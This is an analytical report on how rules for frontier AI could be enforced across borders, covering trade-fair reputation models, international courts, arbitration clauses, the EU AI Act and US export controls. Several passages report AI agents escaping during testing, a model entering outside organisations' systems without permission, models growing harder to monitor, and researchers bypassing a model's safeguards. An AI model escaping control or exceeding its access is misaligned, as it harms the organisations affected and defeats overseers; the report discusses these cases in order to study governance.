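Paul Milgrom, Douglass North and Barry Weingast studied the fairs in Champagne, in France, where merchants from all over Europe met in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries. The merchants often traded on samples and promises. A merchant who delivered bad cloth could be far away before the buyer noticed, and a judge at the fair could not seize goods in another country.

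*The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) begins with merchants who keep changing partners. When two merchants trade, each earns 1 if both are honest and nothing if both cheat. If only one cheats, he earns α, which is more than 1, and the honest one loses β. The victim may never meet the cheat again, so the cheat's next partner has to punish him by cheating him once. The cheat must accept this by trading honestly in that round, after which everyone forgives him.

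Let δ be the weight a merchant puts on the next trade relative to this one. The arrangement is stable if

δ ≥ (α − 1)/(1 + β), so that cheating doesn't pay, and

δ ≥ β/(1 + β), so that a cheat prefers accepting his punishment to resisting it.

Both conditions have 1 + β in the denominator because a merchant who misbehaves now gives up the 1 he would have earned in the next round and loses β as well. If α = 2 and β = 1.5, the first condition requires δ to be at least 0.4 and the second requires at least 0.6. With these numbers, a merchant needs more patience to accept a punishment than to stay honest. Similarly, a government might be willing to keep to a treaty's cap but refuse to pay the penalty if caught exceeding it.

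All this assumes that everyone knows who cheated, which becomes too expensive as trade grows. In the model, a judge solves the problem by keeping a record:

1. Before a trade, each merchant pays the judge to find out whether the other has an unpaid judgment against him.
2. A merchant who was cheated can sue, but only if he made that enquiry first.
3. The judge hears the case and may award damages.
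4. If the loser doesn't pay, the judge tells anyone who asks, and other merchants stop dealing with him on good terms.

The second step gives merchants who might not check on strangers for the good of the community a reason to do so, which is to keep their own right to sue. Their fees also pay the judge. He could demand bribes from honest traders by threatening to damage their reputations. Milgrom and colleagues show that the system can survive some threats of this kind, but they don't examine all of them.

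An AI court could keep a similar register of developers with unpaid judgments. Chip makers and data-centre owners would have to consult it before each large sale or lease, or lose the right to bring their own claims. This would be cheap to run, but it might work less well than it did at the fairs. A cloth merchant had to come back to the fair to earn a living, whereas a developer that already had enough chips might not need the market for a year or two. Each merchant was also a small part of the trade, while a chip maker that sells mostly to a handful of developers would lose a large share of its revenue by refusing one of them.

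### Five ways of carrying out a judgment

Existing courts and tribunals depend on quite different people to give their rulings effect.

| System | Who can lose a case | Who carries out the ruling | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Court of Justice | States that have accepted its jurisdiction | The losing state; the Security Council may step in | Any permanent member can veto enforcement |
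| World Trade Organization | Member states | The winning state, through authorised trade retaliation | A small winner has little trade to withhold, and the appeals body stopped working in 2019 |
| International Criminal Court | Individuals | States that arrest suspects | A government can let a suspect leave |
| EU Court of Justice, when it fines member states | Member states | EU officials, who can deduct fines from payments owed | The state must be owed EU money |
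| International commercial arbitration | Parties that agreed to arbitrate | National courts, which can seize assets | The loser must have assets within reach |

The International Court of Justice comes closest to Kelsen's idea, but it lacks the link between court and council that he wanted. Article 94 of the UN Charter obliges states to comply with judgments against them and lets the winner turn to the Security Council if the loser doesn't. *The World Court's Enforcement Dilemma* (Garay, Hathaway and Zhang, 2026) says the Council has never enforced a judgment and most likely never will. After the United States lost to Nicaragua in 1986, it vetoed a Council resolution calling on it to comply.

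States have obeyed most of the final judgments of the International Court of Justice, though sometimes very slowly. Albania took about 45 years to honour an award to Britain over warships damaged by mines in the Corfu Channel. But this record probably overstates the Court's ability to secure compliance, because states that expect to defy it can usually avoid accepting its jurisdiction. The record is therefore weak evidence of how the United States or China would treat a ruling on an AI model that either considered vital to its security.

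The World Trade Organization leaves enforcement to the state that wins a dispute. If the loser doesn't change the offending policy, the winner can get permission to suspend trade benefits it would otherwise owe. This is close to a countermeasure, except that a third party has first decided who was right. The system proved vulnerable to a shortage of judges. The United States blocked new appointments to the Appellate Body, which hears appeals, and by December 2019 too few members remained to take new cases. A losing state could then keep a judgment from becoming final by appealing to a body that was unable to rule. If an AI treaty let each party block the appointment of judges, a government that expected to lose could disable the court without breaking the cap.

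The EU Court of Justice has an easier task because the EU regularly pays money to its member states. When Poland did not pay fines the Court had imposed, the European Commission deducted them from EU funds due to Poland, without having to enter the country or persuade another government to act.

An AI treaty could copy this if its members received something valuable through a common body. Suppose that body allocated 20,000 advanced chips a year to a member, and the court fined the member 5,000 chips for ignoring an illegal training run. The body would deliver 15,000 the next year. This could work well against a country that imports its chips, but it would have little effect on the United States, because American companies design most of the advanced chips the body would allocate.

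Arbitration has the widest reach against companies. Under the New York Convention of 1958, courts in member countries must enforce foreign arbitral awards, with a short list of exceptions. If a company loses an arbitration in Singapore and refuses to pay, a court in London may freeze its bank account there. Frontier AI developers have customers, offices and rented data centres in many countries, so they would find it hard to keep all their assets out of these courts' reach.

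The five systems suggest that a ruling is easiest to enforce when someone obliged to respect it already holds something the loser wants. The EU holds money, and a national court has power over a bank account. The International Court of Justice has nothing comparable, and the International Criminal Court has to wait until a suspect is within reach of a government willing to arrest them.

### Learning from the International Criminal Court

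The International Criminal Court tries people for genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression. Pearce argues in *Enforcing an AI Moratorium* that anyone designing an AI treaty should study the Court, despite the differences. He considers nuclear and chemical weapons treaties an incomplete model because private companies do most AI development. The Court is the leading example of an international body that enforces obligations on someone other than a state.

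Pearce is particularly worried about a company that develops AI unlawfully in one country and profits from it in another. A regulator in the second country can't be expected to review everything the company does abroad. A finding by an international court would give every regulator the same answer about whether the company broke the law, much as the judge at the fair did for the merchants.

He first recommends borrowing the principle of complementarity, under which the Court takes a case only if national authorities are unwilling or unable to deal with it genuinely. If a developer exceeded the cap in Alberta, Canada would have the first chance to investigate, and the international court would step in only if Canada did nothing or held a sham trial. Governments would find this easier to accept than a court that could take any case it chose, and most cases would stay with officials who already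 had the power to enter the building.

Under complementarity, however, the international court would gain jurisdiction over the Alberta run when Canada refused to act, which is when Canada would be least likely to help. The court would need that help because Canada would control the data centre, the police and most of the witnesses.

Pearce proposes borrowing the duties to cooperate in Part 9 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court. Members must arrest suspects, hand over evidence and help freeze assets. These duties would be useful in an AI case because the evidence might be in four countries: the chips in Canada, the engineers in Britain, the company's accounts in Ireland and the chip maker's sales records in the United States. Even if Canada refused to cooperate, the other three might supply enough evidence to prove the size of the training run.

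Member states don't always enforce the Court's arrest warrants. In 2015 South Africa let Sudan's president, Omar al-Bashir, attend a summit in Johannesburg and fly home, although the Court had issued warrants for his arrest. The Court's judges later found that South Africa had broken its obligations. A chief executive has fewer powerful allies than a president and probably wants to travel more, so the threat of arrest might worry her more. But if she stayed in a country that supported her company, a warrant would be no more effective against her than it was against al-Bashir.

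### Trying companies as well as people

Pearce acknowledges that the Court prosecutes only people, while an AI treaty would mainly need to cover corporations. This limit comes from the Rome Statute, not from a principle of international law. In 2016 the Special Tribunal for Lebanon, a UN-backed court, convicted a newspaper company of contempt and fined it €6,000. The fine was trivial, but the case shows that international judges can convict a company when they have jurisdiction over it.

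For AI, fining or closing the company makes more sense than relying on prison for its managers. Hundreds of people may contribute to one training run, and an executive could plausibly say that her engineers miscounted the FLOP. The company can't avoid liability so easily if the treaty makes it responsible for the total, whoever made the mistake. Personal liability would still be useful against someone who hid a run or falsified records, since a rich enough company might treat a fine as a business expense.

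The treaty would have to state explicitly that individuals who break its rules commit a crime. The Nuremberg tribunal, which tried Nazi leaders, derived personal guilt for waging aggressive war partly from the Kellogg–Briand Pact of 1928, in which states renounced war. As von Bernstorff explains in Bergsmo and Buis, Kelsen objected that only states could break the Pact, so it could not have made anyone a criminal. He supported punishing the defendants, but thought the Allies had made new law and applied it to past acts. Similarly, if only governments had promised to keep a cap, an engineer who helped exceed it would not be guilty of anything under international law.

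Pearce concedes that states are unlikely to place dangerous AI development under an international criminal court, and that seems right. His case for studying the Court's rules on jurisdiction and cooperation doesn't depend on their doing so, because an AI treaty could adopt those rules for a tribunal that imposed only fines or bans on sales.

### Consent as the price of a licence or of chips

A treaty could have companies consent to a court's jurisdiction themselves, instead of asking governments to submit them to it. Each member state would license large training runs, and a developer would get a licence only if it agreed to arbitrate any dispute about the cap. Chip makers could require the same agreement in their sales contracts.

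Disputes over internet domain names already work in a similar way. Anyone who registers a .com name agrees in the contract to let a panel decide complaints from trademark owners. The panel can order the name transferred, and the registrar, the company that manages the registration, carries out the order unless the loser goes to court within ten business days. The panel doesn't need police because the registrar controls the name.

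A workable clause for developers would need at least these parts:

- **A claimant.** A treaty body is not a party to a chip contract, so the contract would have to give it the right to bring a claim.
- **Access to evidence.** The developer would agree in advance to produce its training records, and the arbitrators could rule against it if the records were missing.
- **A deposit.** The developer would place money with a bank that had to pay it out on the arbitrators' order.
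- **A supply rule.** The seller would have to stop deliveries and technical support if the developer ignored an award.

If a developer stood to gain $2 billion by breaking a rule and had an even chance of being caught, the deposit would have to be at least $4 billion to deter it. Few companies would leave that much money idle. An insurer might guarantee the sum for a yearly premium, and would then want detailed information about what the developer was training.

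Developers could object that consent under such pressure isn't really consent. The European Court of Human Rights considered this problem in 2018, in a case brought by the German speed skater Claudia Pechstein, who could not compete professionally without accepting sports arbitration. The judges regarded the arbitration as compulsory but did not reject it for that reason. They required the arbitrators to offer the guarantees of a fair trial, and found a violation because she had been denied a public hearing. Courts elsewhere might be stricter, but a fair procedure would probably answer much of the objection.

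National courts might also refuse to enforce an award that looked like a criminal penalty, since the New York Convention lets them reject awards that offend their public policy. The clause would be safer if it described the payment as the agreed price of breaking a contract and kept it in proportion to the harm. But a payment large enough to deter a rich developer may look like a punishment to a judge.

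Commercial pressure is likely to be a bigger obstacle. A chip maker that added the clause on its own would risk losing customers to one that didn't, so governments would have to require it of all sellers. Even then, the clause would bind only developers that needed a licence from a member state or chips from its companies. A Chinese developer using Chinese chips would not have to sign it unless China had joined the treaty. Arbitration is therefore useful against a company that wants access to foreign markets, but of little use against a government that is helping its own developer to cheat.

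### Can a court keep up with a training run?

Suppose a developer plans a run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP, three times the cap, and spreads it evenly over 100 days. At 40 per cent of peak speed, this takes about 87,000 H100s. The run passes the cap of 10^26 FLOP on day 34. If inspectors notice it on day 20 and bring a case on day 22, the judges have less than 12 days to stop it in time. With ten times as many chips, the run would pass the cap on the fourth day and finish on the tenth. Both runs are shorter than the six months in Canada's notice rule.

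Courts can act fast. The special panels that settle disputes at the Olympic Games aim to rule within 24 hours. In March 1999 the International Court of Justice took about a day to order the United States to do what it could to delay the execution of Walter LaGrand, a German citizen in Arizona. Arizona executed him the day the order was issued. In 2001 the Court held that such orders, called provisional measures, are legally binding.

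Since that ruling, states have complied with provisional measures only about half the time, and the rate is falling, according to the Columbia journal article *Provisional Measures at the Crossroads*. Magliveras (2025) reports that Venezuela "categorically" rejected the Court's May 2025 order against it in a territorial dispute with Guyana. He also concludes that the Court won't investigate breaches of provisional measures on its own initiative, so the other party has to complain. An order to pause a training run would require a government to give up an advantage immediately, before the case was proved, so even a compliance rate of one half might be optimistic.

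States are much better at sending the Court paperwork. The international law blog Völkerrechtsblog puts compliance with procedural orders, such as those requiring a progress report, at 100 per cent. In January 2026 the Court published all twelve of Myanmar's reports in the genocide case brought by The Gambia, along with The Gambia's comments on them. An AI court could likewise order a government to report a developer's chip use every week and let other governments check the figures. A government could lie in a report, but inspectors would then have a specific figure to disprove. Any such court would need limits on AI development that outsiders can verify and audit, and Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, think such limits are possible for frontier AI.

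A treaty could also require developers to get a permit before starting a large training run. Starting without one would be a breach from the first day, however many FLOP the run eventually used, and this would be much easier for the treaty body to prove. A developer that was refused a permit could appeal but could not start the run until the court ruled, so a slow court would delay the run instead of giving the developer time to finish it.

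Developers would want the court to rule by a deadline, since a two-month appeal is a long wait for a ten-day training run. The treaty would have to state whether the run may begin if the judges miss that deadline. If it may, a developer could gain by submitting more documents than the judges can review in time, and if it may not, a rival government could use the same tactic to delay the run.

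## How one state can enforce rules on a foreign developer

A government can act alone, without waiting for a treaty or an international court, against whatever part of a foreign developer it can reach. International law lets it make rules about conduct abroad but normally forbids it from enforcing them there. Both principles come from a legal dispute over a collision at sea.

### The collision behind the *Lotus* case

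On 2 August 1926 the French steamer *Lotus* hit a Turkish coal ship on the high seas, and eight Turks died. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, Turkish police arrested Lieutenant Demons, the French officer who had been on watch. A Turkish court sentenced him to 80 days in prison and a small fine. France objected that only French courts could try a French officer for what he had done aboard a French ship. In 1927 the Permanent Court of International Justice split six to six, and the president's casting vote decided the case for Turkey.

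The majority held that states are broadly free to apply their laws to events abroad unless some rule forbids it. States have since retreated from this position. A 1958 convention reserves collision cases for the ship's flag state and the officer's own country, and most governments now expect a state to have a real link to the foreign conduct it regulates, such as effects at home. The ban on using force or compulsion abroad remains much more widely accepted. Turkey had complied with it, since its police arrested Demons only after he entered a Turkish port.

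Computers make it easier for a state to break the ban on enforcing its laws inside another country. In 2000 FBI agents lured two Russian hackers to Seattle, captured their passwords and used them to copy files from computers in Russia. Russia's security service later opened a criminal case against one of the agents. If European officials logged into a Californian data centre and shut down a model, the United States could object on the same grounds, even though no official had entered the country.

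So a state has to work with what the developer brings within its territory. A Californian company that does business in Europe usually has several things there:

| What the developer has in Europe | What European authorities can do | How the developer can limit the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Current sales | Order it to stop supplying a model | Give up those customers |
| Access for future models | Refuse to let them onto the market | Sell elsewhere first |
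| A subsidiary | Search its offices and demand its records | Sell through an independent reseller |
| Bank accounts and unpaid invoices | Freeze or seize the money | Ask customers to pay in advance, and move the money out quickly |
| Staff | Question them, and prosecute them if they commit crimes | Employ them outside Europe |
| Data centres, owned or rented | Inspect or close them | Serve European customers from another country |

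A developer can avoid most of these measures at some expense. Avoiding the first two means giving up the European market, so market access is the EU's strongest means of enforcing its rules on a company whose offices and computers are all in California.

### How the EU AI Act applies to a Californian company

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) covers any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Suppose a San Francisco developer with annual worldwide sales of €40 billion starts selling its newest model in France. The Act then works roughly as follows.

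1. The developer must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of what it used for training. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists these duties for every provider of a general-purpose model.
2. If training took more than 10^25 FLOP, the Act as adopted presumes that the model poses a systemic risk. The developer must then notify the Commission, test the model, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.
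3. Before the first sale, the developer must appoint a representative established in the EU and give it a written mandate, under the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*.
4. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can demand documents and get access to the model to evaluate it.
5. The Commission can require the developer to obey its duties, to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These powers are in the European Commission's *Article 93*.
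6. The Commission can fine the developer up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

The threshold in the second step is low by current standards, since ten thousand H100s would pass it in about a month.

The representative is the AI Office's contact in Europe and must keep a copy of the technical documents. It doesn't have to pay the developer's fines. But if it has reason to think the developer is breaking the Act, it must resign and tell the AI Office why. The developer would then have to find another representative before it could lawfully put a new model on the market, and a firm that values its reputation might not want the job.

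For a company with sales above €500 million, 3 per cent of sales is more than €15 million, so the percentage sets the maximum fine. For the San Francisco developer, the maximum would be €1.2 billion, or about eleven days of sales. A developer that expected a forbidden model to put it a year ahead of its rivals might decide the fine was worth paying. Withdrawal is harder to accept because it lasts until the company fixes the problem.

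A developer that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it from European customers within hours. But if the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers produced by training, which are needed to run the model), a recall can't retrieve the copies people have already downloaded.

The Act mainly regulates models on the European market, so it would hardly apply to a model that a company trained in Nevada and kept for its own researchers.

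### What the Commission has done since August 2026

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

Shortly before enforcement began, the EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the legislators' reasons, lists two new prohibitions, new enforcement powers for the AI Office, and later dates for the rules on high-risk AI systems, which are those used for sensitive purposes such as hiring. The August date for general-purpose models did not change. While the amendment was still a proposal, Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* noted that it would not directly affect the Commission's powers over providers of these models.

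The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed to Euractiv that this was the first use of the new powers (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). Mätzler, whose firm acts as European representative for some developers, describes the Office's earlier approach as very cooperative and thinks it now expects companies to have their documents ready.

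In September, European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier answered a question about OpenAI's escaped agents by reminding companies that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the Commission had not publicly raised a recall over specific incidents before.

The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic concerned two incidents from the summer, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). One was the attack on Hugging Face. In the other, an Anthropic model got into the systems of three outside organisations without permission. The companies had volunteered documents, which the AI Office found insufficient. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents. One plausible difficulty is that an agent can escape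 during testing, before the company has put the model on any market.

In November the Commission asked both companies more questions. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) relays a report that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are harder to monitor. By late November these inquiries had not led to a fine or withdrawal.

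Four months is too soon to call the Act ineffective, since a regulator has to establish facts before it punishes anyone. A more reasonable concern is whether the AI Office can check the answers developers give it. The Office has more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Lawfare reports that the research group Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 people by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone. Uuk describes an open letter arguing that the EU needs its own means of verifying compute use and test results, because the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves.

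### If the company has nothing in Europe

The Commission can collect its fines through national courts in EU countries, which can seize property there. Suppose the San Francisco developer has closed its Paris office and emptied its European accounts. If it still has customers in Europe, they probably owe it money, and a court can order them to pay the authorities instead. If it has no customers there either, the Commission would have to ask an American court to collect the €1.2 billion, and the court would almost certainly refuse.

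Chief Justice John Marshall stated the rule in 1825: "The Courts of no country execute the penal laws of another." In 1892 the US Supreme Court said that, to tell a penalty from other debts, a judge should ask whether the foreign law punishes a wrong against the public or compensates someone who was harmed. A California statute makes much the same distinction. The state's courts will generally enforce a foreign judgment for money, but the statute does not cover foreign taxes, fines or other penalties.

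Judges give several reasons for refusing to collect another state's fines. Collecting them helps that state exercise its power on foreign soil, which is close to what the *Lotus* judgment forbids. A judge would also have to decide whether each foreign penalty was acceptable, and might embarrass her own government by rejecting a friendly country's law or accepting a hostile one's. And if only one country collected foreign fines, its companies would pay them while foreign companies ignored that country's fines.

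These reasons are good when two states have agreed on nothing, but they are much weaker once the states share a rule. EU countries have collected one another's fines under a common scheme since the 2000s. An AI treaty could include a similar clause, so that an American court would treat a European fine for breaking the treaty's cap like an American one.

The refusal covers fines but not compensation. If an escaped agent deleted a French hospital's records and a French court awarded the hospital €5 million in damages, a California court could probably enforce the award, as long as the French court had jurisdiction over the company and gave it a fair hearing.

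Data protection authorities in France, Italy, Greece and the Netherlands have fined the American facial recognition company Clearview AI around €100 million in total for collecting photographs of people's faces from the internet. When the Dutch authority announced its €30.5 million fine in 2024, the company answered that it had no office or customers in the EU and that the decision was unenforceable. The authority then said it would look into holding the company's directors personally responsible. That could make travel to the Netherlands risky for them, but it doesn't get the fine paid.

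Clearview had nothing to lose in Europe, whereas most frontier AI developers earn money there. A company with no European assets might still pay a fine to keep its customers. Suppose the San Francisco developer looks three years ahead, makes €2 billion a year in Europe and would spend €0.2 billion a year on complying. Staying is worth

3 × (2 − 0.2) = €5.4 billion,

so it pays the €1.2 billion and stays. If it made only €0.5 billion a year there, staying would be worth €0.9 billion and it would leave. And if complying meant giving up a model that would earn it €10 billion elsewhere, it would leave in both cases. Market access can therefore secure testing and paperwork from a company that wants to sell in Europe, but it is a weak way to stop a training run on which the company has bet its future.

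### What Washington did in June 2026

A developer's home state can reach its managers, its offices and most of its money. For example, Anthropic released two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026, and the Commerce Department of its home state, the United States, applied export controls to both three days later.

The order barred access by foreign nationals, whether inside or outside the United States. American export law has long treated showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's country. But Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. A letter was enough to enforce the order, without officials entering a data centre, because breaking export controls can mean heavy fines and prison.

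The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had got round Fable 5's safeguards and made it find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic replied that several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same ones. It nevertheless trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. It also promised the government earlier access to new models, quick reports of serious misuse, and computing power for government research. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed this on X (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, and Mythos 5 returned to a limited set of American organisations.

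The order also affected OpenAI, which it didn't name. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners at the government's request, and the administration approved a wider launch in early July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the threat of similar treatment makes the government's "voluntary framework" for new models voluntary in name only. An executive order of 2 June had expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement.

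*Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) concludes from the order's quick reversal that such a restriction is hard to sustain while comparable models remain available elsewhere. This is a fair criticism of the order as a way to keep a capability from foreigners, but the order worked very well as a way to compel a developer. Within 18 days, Anthropic had changed its safeguards and given the government commitments that the EU would have needed months of procedure to obtain.

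The order depended on Anthropic keeping the weights on servers it controlled. As *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) points out, developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, so export controls on such models have to work at some other point. The order also did not restrict training, so Anthropic could have spent those 18 days training a successor.

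Another weakness of home-state power as a substitute for international enforcement is that the home state decides when to use it. European customers lost Fable 5 along with everyone else, and their governments had no say. They couldn't read the rules Washington now applies because the administration has not published its framework. Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders don't know which models the framework covers or whether it prevents developers from sharing models with other governments. The Center for American Progress, where Conner works, accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a model, but worries that a president could use the same secret power to punish a company he dislikes. It points out that the administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over a separate dispute. It wants Congress to require disclosure and judicial review.

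### Registration that buyers must check

The United States has much more power over foreign developers than the EU, whose reach is limited, but of the two only the EU has published its rules. Some proposals would strengthen national enforcement by using ordinary domestic law to make others refuse to deal with a violator, which is a form of outcasting.

One tool is a national register of frontier models, which Hadfield first proposed in 2023 with Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly and develops in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026). Anyone who wanted to deploy a very large model in a country would first have to tell that country's government, in confidence, how much compute and data went into the model, what tests the developer had run, and what the developer knew about the model's abilities and risks. The model wouldn't have to meet any safety standard, because the register's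 purpose at first is just to let officials see what models exist. Hadfield observes that the United States has registers for cars, pesticides and medical devices, but had none for AI models when she wrote.

The state would enforce its rules by placing a duty on buyers. A business that bought an AI service would have to check that the model was on the register, or face a penalty. Similarly, an employer must check that a new worker has the right to work in the country, and a bank must check that a company exists before it opens an account.

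Suppose Canada passed such a law and a Toronto bank wanted to use a model from a developer in Shenzhen. The bank's software would check the Canadian register, perhaps every time it sent the model a request. If officials found a serious danger and suspended the registration, the bank would have to stop using the model at once. Hadfield calls this an off-switch. Canada would be enforcing its own rule against a Canadian bank, so it would not need to find, fine or question anyone in China.

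A suspension in Canada alone might cost the developer only a few per cent of its sales. The effect would be much larger if a group of countries recognised one another's suspensions, which they could do by changing their own laws, without creating a new organisation. They would want strict limits on who could trigger a suspension, because a mistaken one would cut off hospitals and banks in all of those countries at once.

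The register would be least useful against a model that has no commercial buyers. Hadfield asks whether a business should have to check a model it downloads and runs only for itself. A hobbyist who did the same would be even harder to police. If a developer kept its best model in-house, there would be no buyer to check it.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes pressing states to regulate their own developers. An International AI Organization would certify countries, rather than companies, that supervise their developers to an agreed minimum standard. Countries in the scheme would ban imports of products made with AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell them advanced chips. Each country's own regulators would supervise its companies, so a government with a leading developer wouldn't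 have to let foreign inspectors see the company's secrets.

The plan borrows from three existing systems:

| System | Who sets the standard | Who applies the pressure | What a failing country faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | International Civil Aviation Organization | Countries its airlines fly to | Limits on new routes, or bans |
| Shipping | International Maritime Organization | Ports its ships visit | More inspections and detained ships |
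| Money laundering | Financial Action Task Force (FATF) | Foreign governments and banks | Extra checks that make payments slower and dearer |

In 2015 the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) publicly flagged serious safety problems in Thailand's supervision of its airlines. Japan and South Korea blocked new flights by Thai carriers, and the United States downgraded the country's safety rating. Thailand created a new aviation authority and re-examined its airlines, and ICAO removed the flag in 2017. ICAO had no power to ground aircraft, so other countries enforced the rules through their existing control over their own airports.

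FATF is an even better example of enforcement without a sovereign. The G7 countries set it up in 1989, and its recommendations are enforced and largely obeyed even though they aren't legally binding. FATF publishes a grey list of countries with weak controls, and banks are wary of doing business there. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold of the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that grey-listing reduces the money flowing into a country by 7.6 per cent of its annual output on average. Pakistan was on the list from 2018 to 2022 and passed more than a dozen laws to get off it.

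However, critics of FATF have long complained that countries pass laws to satisfy its assessors while money laundering continues. An AI certificate would carry the same risk. A country could set up a regulator with an impressive charter but only ten employees, none of whom had ever examined a training run.

The most original part of the plan by Trager and colleagues is that it makes enforcement a condition of certification. Members of such a scheme are normally tempted to keep buying from an outsider and let the others bear the loss of trade. Under this plan, a member that did so would lose its own certificate, and therefore its AI trade with the other members. Suppose there are ten members, and each gains 2 from trading AI products with any one other member or with a small outsider. A member that refuses to cut off the outsider keeps trade worth 2 but loses trade worth 9 × 2 = 18, so it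 will enforce.

But if trade with the outsider is worth 25, the member does better by leaving the scheme. The threat works only while trade with the outsider is worth less to each member than trade with all the other members combined. If the United States stayed out, the threat would probably fail for many countries, because most frontier AI developers are American. If China stayed out, it might fail for some. The plan therefore needs at least one of them inside from the start. It could then be quite effective at stopping developers from setting up in smaller countries with no rules.

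Customs officers can identify uncertified aircraft parts by their serial numbers and missing paperwork, but they could not tell by looking at a car whether an uncertified model had helped design it. They would have to rely on manufacturers to say which models they had used. A ban on access to the models themselves would be easier to enforce. The plan also covers only civilian AI, so it would not apply to a government that trained the same model under military authority.

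### A state's duty to control what happens on its territory

A state may also have a legal complaint when another government does nothing about a dangerous developer. In the 1920s and 1930s, fumes from a smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, drifted across the border and damaged farms in Washington State. The smelter belonged to a private company, but a tribunal held Canada responsible. The tribunal found that no state may let people use its territory to cause serious harm by fumes in another state. It awarded damages and set limits on the smelter's emissions.

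Lawyers call the modern version of this duty "due diligence". A government must take reasonable steps to prevent harm from crossing the border, but it doesn't have to guarantee that none will. A post on a Columbia Law School blog about recent environmental rulings explains that the International Court of Justice and the law of the sea tribunal both call for an objective test of what is reasonable, rather than leaving that to the government itself. The test takes account of scientific knowledge, international standards and the risk of harm.

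It is uncertain whether courts would extend these rulings from pollution to AI, but the reasoning carries over fairly easily. Suppose an AI agent escaped from a test in California and wiped the records of a hospital in Lyon. France would ask what the United States had required of the developer, and whether officials had acted after earlier escapes. The United States would struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen the danger, since the heads of AI companies have been describing it in public. *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* (Koh and Walton, 2026) treats those warnings as a reason for urgent legal work between states. The warnings could also be evidence of what a careful government should have known.

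If the United States had breached the duty, France could demand compensation and take countermeasures, even without an AI treaty. Due diligence is therefore the only one of these tools that doesn't need a new law. But France would have to prove that American carelessness led to the harm, and American courts and officials would rarely want to supply the evidence. The United States hasn't accepted the International Court of Justice's general jurisdiction, so there might be no court to hear the claim. Most claims would also arise after the damage, which is too late if the damage is very large.

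States removed the first of these problems for satellites in a 1972 convention. It requires the launching state to pay for any damage a satellite does on the ground, even if no one was careless. When a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union eventually paid C$3 million, about half of what Canada had claimed. A similar rule for AI would give governments a strong reason to supervise their developers, so the governments with the most developers would be the last to sign it.

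### Would developers move somewhere laxer?

If the United States imposed a strict cap, a developer might look for a more permissive country, much as shipowners choose where to register their ships. More than 40 per cent of the world's merchant tonnage flies the flag of Liberia, Panama or the Marshall Islands, partly because registering there is cheap and easy.

A company that left San Francisco for a lax country would still be bound by rules based on sales. Its duties under the EU AI Act would not change, just as a Liberian ship must pass inspection when it docks in Rotterdam. It would escape the power Washington used in June, which is the one best suited to stopping a training run. But moving would be difficult and expensive. A shipowner can change flags by filing papers, while a frontier AI developer would have to persuade thousands of engineers to emigrate and find a very large supply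 of chips and electricity. American export controls could also stop it from taking its chips and best models. Relocation is therefore less of a risk with existing companies than with the next generation, which could start in a lax country.

Developers are more likely to keep products away from strict markets than to move their headquarters. In 2024 Meta withheld from the EU a model that could interpret images, citing unclear regulation. Sometimes a company instead follows the strictest rule everywhere, because running two versions costs more. The American legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the Brussels effect. The effect should be fairly strong for rules about how companies train or test a model, since few would train a €1 billion model twice, but weak for rules about release, because a company can easily switch off access in one region.

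### Regulators who side with their own industry

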